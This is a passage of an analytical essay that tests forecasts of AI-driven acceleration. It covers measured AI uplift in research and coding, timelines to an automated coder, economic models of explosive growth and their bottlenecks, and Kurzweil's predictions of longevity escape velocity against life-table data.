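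The work that AI can't yet do also limits how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a mild case, in which engineers merge so much AI-written code that human review has become a bottleneck. Tadepalli replies that the speedup depends on how fast the human share shrinks. From METR's time horizons he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work, so two doublings would leave 16 percent of it. This assumes that long tasks are the hard ones, but choosing a research direction may be hard without taking long. Anthropic tested such judgement by asking models for the next step in real research sessions. An AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time when the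 researcher had taken a wrong turn, but it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds, even as ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical limits approach. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, cite him in saying that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

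Estimates of *r* already reflect part of this objection, because they come from actual progress, during which ideas were getting harder to find. An *r* above 1 means that effort more than made up for the difficulty, but *r* may not stay at that level. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that efficiency has a ceiling and that progress may slow before reaching it. They estimate that an explosion starting with GPT-6 could still produce a 100,000-fold gain, or about 17 doublings. In the simple model, the pace at the end of those doublings would be about twice the starting pace if *r* is 1.07, seven times if it is 1.2 and more than 200 times if it is 1.89. Thorstad's doubts therefore look strong against an unlimited explosion but weaker against a large, finite burst, whose size depends on *r*, which nobody has measured well.

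### How much AI speeds up the work now

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, so an uplift of 1 means no change in speed. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers listed their tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

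METR (2026) then repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but the interval around each estimate included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial for this reason, and 30 to 50 percent of those asked had withheld tasks from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

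Withholding a few tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 10 percent. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of 25 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most. That fits METR's explanation, although no reanalysis can measure the speedup on tasks that developers didn't submit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models bring "material acceleration", but the trial can't measure its size.

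Surveys give larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them, and the median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work, depending on the wording. The two differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, around when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to adjust such estimates downward. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

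Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and its staff have reasons to think well of the product. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is less subjective, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

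Kwa estimated the uplift in researchers' productivity from producing eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 for researchers makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, because their computing power does not increase as well. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

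### Turning uplift into a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now uses uplift to forecast a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

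The AI Futures Project explained the new method in August 2026. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 is no help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 now, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months:

1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. That takes log₂ 19, or 4.25 doublings.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

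Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Target of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
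| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |

The target has little effect on the length of the wait. Setting it at 32, as in the full version of the project's model, adds only four months. Present uplift matters a lot if it is close to 1, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the figure for the new developers in METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound. The doubling time matters in every case because the whole wait is proportional to it.

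It is also the input with the weakest evidence. Kokotajlo starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The project lengthens this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again to five, partly in deference to colleagues. But the first survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second covered a broader group and supplied a geometric mean. Because the first value is so near 1, a steady bias among employees would not necessarily leave the trend intact, as the project argues it would. If the true uplift in the first survey was 1.5, uplift minus 1 doubled only 2.6 times instead of 3.6. If it was below 1, as METR's first trial found for its developers, uplift minus 1 was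 negative and had no doubling time.

Kokotajlo takes some confidence from two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, which give similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the project admits that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views. Since August, its forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen should give a later date, because governments or companies may slow development.

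The Automated Coder would still need people to choose research directions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses a worked example from the project in which it takes another 18 months to reach an AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Adding this to Kokotajlo's 21 months puts that AI's arrival in November 2029. In Gan's version, the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half only three, a pattern characteristic of hyperbolic growth. This pattern results from assuming that research becomes ten times as productive along the way. Gan also assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace.

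### What forecasters expect

In repeated surveys, AI researchers have estimated the chance that technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. Their estimates have stayed fairly stable, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), although the expected date for such machines moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about when the speed-up could start than about how strong it would be.

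Panels have underestimated some of the early steps. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, so the jump was less impressive than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

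In 2025 METR and the institute also asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better algorithms. METR reports median probabilities of 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. If AI outperformed researchers on open-ended month-long projects, the superforecasters would raise theirs to 18 percent, while the experts would stay at about 20. Eighteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that much of the disagreement between the two groups is about what AI will be able to do.

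A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so someone who expects the Automated Coder in May 2028 could consistently agree with the superforecasters' 8 percent. If the deadline were moved to the end of 2030, about 25 percent would seem reasonable. Kokotajlo's dates would leave time for such a burst, but it would probably happen only if experiments needed less computing power than Greenblatt's formula implies and companies and governments allowed it.

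## From capable AI to abundance

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Yet he expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Like many economists, he accepts that AI will keep improving quickly but doubts the last step of the argument, from capable machines to a transformed economy.

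### The claims as growth rates

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) list what some AI insiders expect in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, has described growth of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has described an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They advise first estimating how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate.

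| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

Growth is usually called "explosive" if the world economy grows by at least 30 percent a year. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the American think tank FAI, points out that Tom Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used it in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. By comparison, China averaged about 10 percent a year for three decades, and it could copy methods that richer countries had already developed.

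*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months as an example of technologists' optimism. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more", which anyone can check in early 2028 (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026).

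He doesn't say how much his "universal high income" would be. If it paid each of about 270 million American adults $100,000 a year at today's prices, it would cost $27 trillion a year, nearly the country's whole present output of about $30 trillion. If the government could devote 30 percent of output to it, the economy would first have to triple, which would take 25 years at 4.5 percent annual growth, nearly 12 at 10 percent and about four at 30 percent.

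Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a more precise figure in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models forecast that AI could vastly raise US output. Under the forecast, output could rise from $30 trillion now to $44 trillion by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) calls this nearly double, but it is a rise of 47 percent, or 8 percent a year over five years and 10 percent a year over four.

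Clark's figure closely matches the "extreme" scenario in a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Output is 8.3 percent higher in the "substantial" scenario and 1.6 percent higher in the "modest" one. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios. Only the extreme scenario would satisfy the test claim of 10 percent growth in some year up to 2030.

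### A century of medicine in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make as much progress as people would have made in 50 to 100 years without it.

Amodei reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could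 make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This is plausible, but discoveries look easier in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of equally promising leads that went nowhere.

Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can do:

- Cells, animals and equipment work at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
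- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow things down.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Because of these limits, he rejects the idea of a century of progress in one year. He expects AI to find ways around some of them over time, and notes that regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months because they worked so well. But those trials took place during a pandemic, when many volunteers were soon exposed to the virus. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take much longer unless researchers found a reliable early sign of the disease.

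Amodei thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87 percent in a century and take about 148 years to fall by 95 percent. To fall by 95 percent in ten years, they would have to drop by 26 percent a year. Such a success might add little to GDP, because a cheap cure can replace years of expensive treatment.

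### Why growth could explode

In an ordinary economy, labour is the input that companies can't manufacture. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output. AI that can do people's work would remove this limit, because a company could copy it onto any chip it could buy. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of AI, describe this as letting capital "self-replicate", since companies could use the income from their chips and robots to buy more of them and produce still more.

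In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, growth follows this formula:

growth = s × A − d

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. With values close to today's (20 percent, 0.4 and 5 percent), growth is 3 percent. For full automation to cause explosive growth, the machines must also earn back their cost quickly. If a robot that cost $100,000, including its chips and its share of a factory, produced $100,000 of output a year, *A* would be 1 and growth would be 15 percent. Investing 35 percent of output would raise growth to 30 percent.

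Better technology raises *A*, so growth would keep accelerating as long as technology improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish this from a stronger case in which AI also does all the research and the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. That result depends on returns to research staying high enough.

Davidson also argues from history. For thousands of years, a larger population had more ideas, and better technology then fed a larger population, so growth slowly accelerated. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI workers could restore it because their number would rise with output. Erdil and Besiroglu give this argument similar weight. They examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They considered explosive growth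 plausible but were not confident that it would happen.

### How the slowest task limits the rest

The tenfold limit on partly automated research also applies to the whole economy. If AI makes 90 percent of all work instant and nothing can speed up or replace the rest, everyone can move to the remaining tasks, and output rises tenfold but no further.

A tenfold rise is still enormous, and its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years it means 26 percent growth a year, over twenty years 12 percent, and over fifty years 4.7 percent. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tenth. A bottleneck of this size therefore rules out permanent explosive growth, but not a decade of very fast growth.

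Aghion and colleagues built a growth model around such bottlenecks. It draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, yet growth stays steady and labour still receives about two-thirds of income, because the tasks left to people are essential and expensive. They add that even a superintelligence would face physical limits, such as the maximum efficiency of power plants. Computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

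Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three figures:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks.
2. Firms would find it profitable for about 23 percent of those within ten years.
3. It would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent.

The product is a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Multiplying is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs reflect what AI could do around 2023. If firms used AI for 20 percent of all tasks and it cut the cost of those tasks by a third, the gain would be more than 0.6 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at about 0.7 points a year. O'Neill and colleagues criticize low estimates in general for considering only recent models, and note that high estimates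 assume AGI.

### How easily cheap work replaces scarce work

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch to something that has become cheaper relative to an alternative. If AI's work becomes half as expensive relative to human care and the elasticity is 0.3, people use 23 percent more AI work relative to care and spend a smaller share of their money on it. With an elasticity of 1, they use twice as much and spend the same share. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much, and spending on AI doubles relative to spending on care.

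Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the rise in output when part of the work becomes infinitely productive:

output multiplies by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is that work's share of costs and *σ* is the elasticity. The formula assumes that nobody moves to the remaining work. The last column below shows the result if people do move, in an economy where they originally did everything and can do any job.

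| Elasticity | A third of work automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, everyone moves to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add less than 20 percent to GDP. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which implies a larger gain. Anyone who quotes the smaller gain should mention that it also assumes displaced office workers don't move into the remaining jobs.

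In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, US growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would exceed 6 percent by 2030 and income would become infinite around 2060. These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version in November.

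Computers are part of Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low elasticity. The share of US business income that goes to owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing became cheaper and more plentiful. But if computing became 25,000 times cheaper over that period, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut the share more than a thousandfold. The actual fall corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.96. Their model can explain the difference, because computers kept taking over new tasks. The 0.3 figure therefore applies to a fixed set of uses, while the 0.96 figure includes the effect of people finding new ones.

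Quiggin also says the elasticity of demand for computation is so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades. He calls this a knife-edge. If the elasticity rises clearly above 1, AI could account for a growing share of the economy. If it falls below 1, AI's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and most of the money invested in data centres is lost, even though users benefit.

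The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but they think some work is likely to stay human for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than humans at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That forecast extends METR's chart to physical work, which the chart doesn't measure. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that most jobs involve physical action, and that the case for explosive growth is vaguest about such work because it assumes better robots require more research effort rather than more real-world trials.

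### Signs of an approaching singularity

In a 2015 working paper, published in 2021 as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity. If machines can easily replace labour, an ever larger share of income should go to the machines' owners, and productivity growth should accelerate. If consumers can easily switch to digital goods, those goods should take up a growing share of spending.

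Nordhaus ran seven tests, and five pointed away from a singularity. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be a century or so away. Newer figures give a similarly mixed result:

| Sign of a singularity | Newer US evidence | Present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster economic growth | Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021 between 2002 and 2024 | No |
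| Rising share of income for capital | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 | Yes |
| Rising share of income for computers | About 4.3% around 2000, 3% recently | No |
| Faster underlying productivity growth | Close to zero after excluding the effect of investment | No |

The growth figures come from FAI's *Kurzweilomics revisited*, which attributes the two fast years to the housing bubble and the recovery from the pandemic. The income shares come from Jones and Tonetti, and the productivity estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, capital would receive all income in about 150 years. But most of these figures predate the AI of 2026, and such tests detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

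### How quickly organizations adopt AI

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing a method from developing products, getting people to adopt them, and changing organizations and laws so that the products are useful. Progress in the laboratory speeds up only some of these steps. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still consider AI important.

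Acemoglu similarly says in *AI and growth*, a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, that it takes time to perfect applications and then get complex organizations to adopt them.

The obvious reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train staff and answer their questions. New firms can also organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This reply is strong for software and online services but weaker for hospitals, electricity grids and government offices, where new firms need licences and customers can't easily switch.

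Suppose AI could eventually double the economy's output. The doubling would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if adoption took forty years, 7 points if it took ten, and 15 if it took five. To lift US growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, the doubling would have to happen in about nine years, much faster than electrification.

### Output and jobs so far

Programming is the best place to look for quick effects, because programmers adopted AI early and have few physical tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 percent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work and the other tasks took as long as before. The result therefore looks like an ordinary bottleneck, since people still decide what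 to build, check it and find users. That bottleneck may shrink as AI takes over those tasks too.

National figures are harder to interpret because building data centres raises GDP before anyone knows whether the centres will be useful. Jason Furman of Harvard estimates that spending on data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The article adds that tighter immigration rules raised average productivity by removing many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. An advocate who cites rising GDP or productivity as proof of AI's benefits would need to exclude both effects.

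Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, which they say is consistent with either modest change ahead or the very beginning of extreme change. Companies' own explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effects. Qantas, for example, cited AI when it moved 850 jobs from Australia to India, but Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, thinks the decision fits the airline's long history of outsourcing. He also sees very little productivity growth four years after ChatGPT's release, much as economists in 1987 saw little sign of computers in the productivity statistics despite their widespread use. Productivity did pick up in the 1990s, so a slow start doesn't rule out a later rise.

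### The economists' bet

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

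The list is useful, but not every item is necessary. An economy that automated most of its work within ten years could grow by more than 10 percent a year for a while, even without explosive growth in research. When Quiggin read the discussion of their article, he found that his 2005 review of Kurzweil had already sketched the relevant analysis (*The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin, 2026).

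Moll has also bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the larger share. These odds are fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it is lower. In an earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the same odds against world output growing 30 percent in any year before 2043. Believers in explosive growth have a reason to demand better odds, because their winnings might be worth less to them in a world of abundance.

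The test claim has a lower threshold than Moll's bet, but its deadline is three years earlier. Even if AI could do half of today's cognitive work by the end of 2029, there would be perhaps a one-in-ten chance of the US economy growing 10 percent in a calendar year by 2030, because firms would have to adopt AI on a vast scale almost immediately.

### What stays scarce, and who owns the rest

AI could make software, advice and entertainment almost free while land in popular cities, minerals and electricity stayed expensive. Some people will also keep paying for teachers, carers or performers because they want a human. If a household spends 40 percent of its budget on the things people still pay for and everything else becomes free, it can buy at most 2.5 times as much of those things. But if their supply is fixed and every household has the same extra money, prices rise by that factor and nobody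 gets more. Cheaper construction would help with housing, but much of the benefit could go to landowners.

GDP can miss real gains, as in the earlier example of free tutoring. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can't tell from economic theory alone whether even full automation would raise measured growth once new kinds of goods appear. GDP could also grow very fast without making people much better off, if most of the new output consists of data centres and robots that build more data centres and robots.

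Whether abundance reaches everyone depends as much on who owns capital as on growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of US income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, so workers together receive 0.45 × 1.32, or about 59 percent of what total output would have been, slightly less than the 60 percent they would have received without AI. Owners of capital receive 73 percent instead of 40, so the entire gain goes to them. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

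The writer Martin Ford argues that an economy based on mass markets must decline if workers lose the income they use to buy its products. Decline isn't inevitable, since owners can spend or invest their gains, but the resulting economy would differ from the one Musk describes. O'Neill and colleagues propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income to spread the gains. In the example of $100,000 for every adult, the payments alone would take 30 percent of an economy three times today's size. American governments already spend more than a third of output, so unless the payments replaced existing programmes, total public spending would reach about two-thirds of output.

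## Claims of longer lives and merged or copied minds

Kurzweil expects medicine to start outpacing ageing around 2032, tiny robots to connect brains to computers in the 2030s, and people to back up their minds from the mid-2040s. These forecasts need the same tests as forecasts of AI and economic growth, but computing power is a poor guide to them. Whether they come true depends on how fast death rates fall, how many neurons a device can reach and how much of a brain researchers can map.

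### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Someone who could expect to live another 20 years one January could expect slightly more than 20 the next January. People would still die from accidents and infections.

In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) gave a version of the claim that anyone can check against national death records. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If the risk at every age fell by about 10 percent each calendar year, a person turning 81 would face roughly the same risk as at 80.

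| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Change in a person's own risk as they age one year | Death rates after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Up 8% | 82% of today's |
| 5% | Up 4.5% | 60% of today's |
| 10% | Down 1% | 35% of today's |

De Grey was answering economists who had considered falls of up to 2 percent a year. He argued that progress could compound, because a first treatment that extended healthy life by 30 percent would give people another 20 years to benefit from better ones. But he thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

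Kurzweil has repeatedly postponed the date by which he expects medicine to add more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2001 he wrote that this would happen "within ten years", or by 2011. In *The Playboy interview* (Hochman, 2016), he put it at around 2029 and specified that he meant remaining life expectancy (text in Fight Aging!, *The Playboy Interview with Ray Kurzweil*, 2017). In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), he gave a date of around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people". By October 2025 the date was roughly 2032, according to *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT SHASS, 2025). The predicted date moved 18 years later in the 15 years between 2001 and 2016, but has moved only about three years since.

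The forecast for 2011 failed, and so did two related ones. In January 2005 Kurzweil expected that people would be able to stop ageing within 20 years, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Life Extension* (2005). The book chapter "Machines of Loving Grace" (not Amodei's essay of the same title) reports that in 2009 he claimed technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

### What the life tables show

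Kurzweil based the 2001 forecast on what he called an exponential trend. Life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by almost half a year every year. Even taken at face value, these numbers imply that the annual gain would have reached a full year around 2028 at the earliest, not in 2011. Going from two weeks to half a year is a 13-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings, over at least the hundred years from 1900 to 2000, so each doubling took 27 years or more. Kurzweil expected genomics and related fields to shorten the wait.

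Half a year was also too high, since life expectancy at birth was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries preventing early deaths. Escape velocity depends on how many years adults have left, and that number rose even more slowly. An American aged 65 could expect another 17.2 years in 1990 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of about one month per year.

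A different measure, which follows people born in the same year through their lives, comes close to Kurzweil's figure. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) applied it to 23 rich countries in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. In whichever country had the longest-lived women, women's life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For birth years from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave a gain of only 0.22 to 0.29 years.

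More than half of this slowdown arises because rich countries have already almost eliminated deaths before the age of five. If one in 10 newborns dies in infancy and the rest live to 75, saving all the infants adds 7.5 years to average life expectancy, but if only one in 200 dies, it adds less than five months. Some of the forecasting methods were too pessimistic when Andrade and colleagues tested them on earlier birth years, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. In Switzerland, even if future death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years with each birth year, compared with 0.52 in the earlier period.

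Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, reached a similar conclusion from death records in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and maximum lifespan had not increased, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The researchers thought at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men were likely to reach 100, as sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports. S. Jay Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted in 1990 that gains would slow.

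Sceptics have also been wrong. In the 1960s many thought death rates could fall little further, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then lowered them substantially. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* describes this episode and notes that people have repeatedly outlived supposed limits on lifespan. It also finds that the slowdown is uneven, with parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland still gaining.

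Olshansky and colleagues make an exception in case medicine can markedly slow biological ageing, which their opponents expect it to do. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that past gains came from treating the diseases of old age one by one, so they are a poor guide to treatments for ageing itself, though it admits that no such treatment is yet in wide use. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz expects AI to speed up the search, and in FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* he describes people staying healthy long enough to benefit from each new generation of therapies. Past death rates neither refute nor support this argument, so it has to rest on evidence from drug trials.

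### Fast design, slow trials

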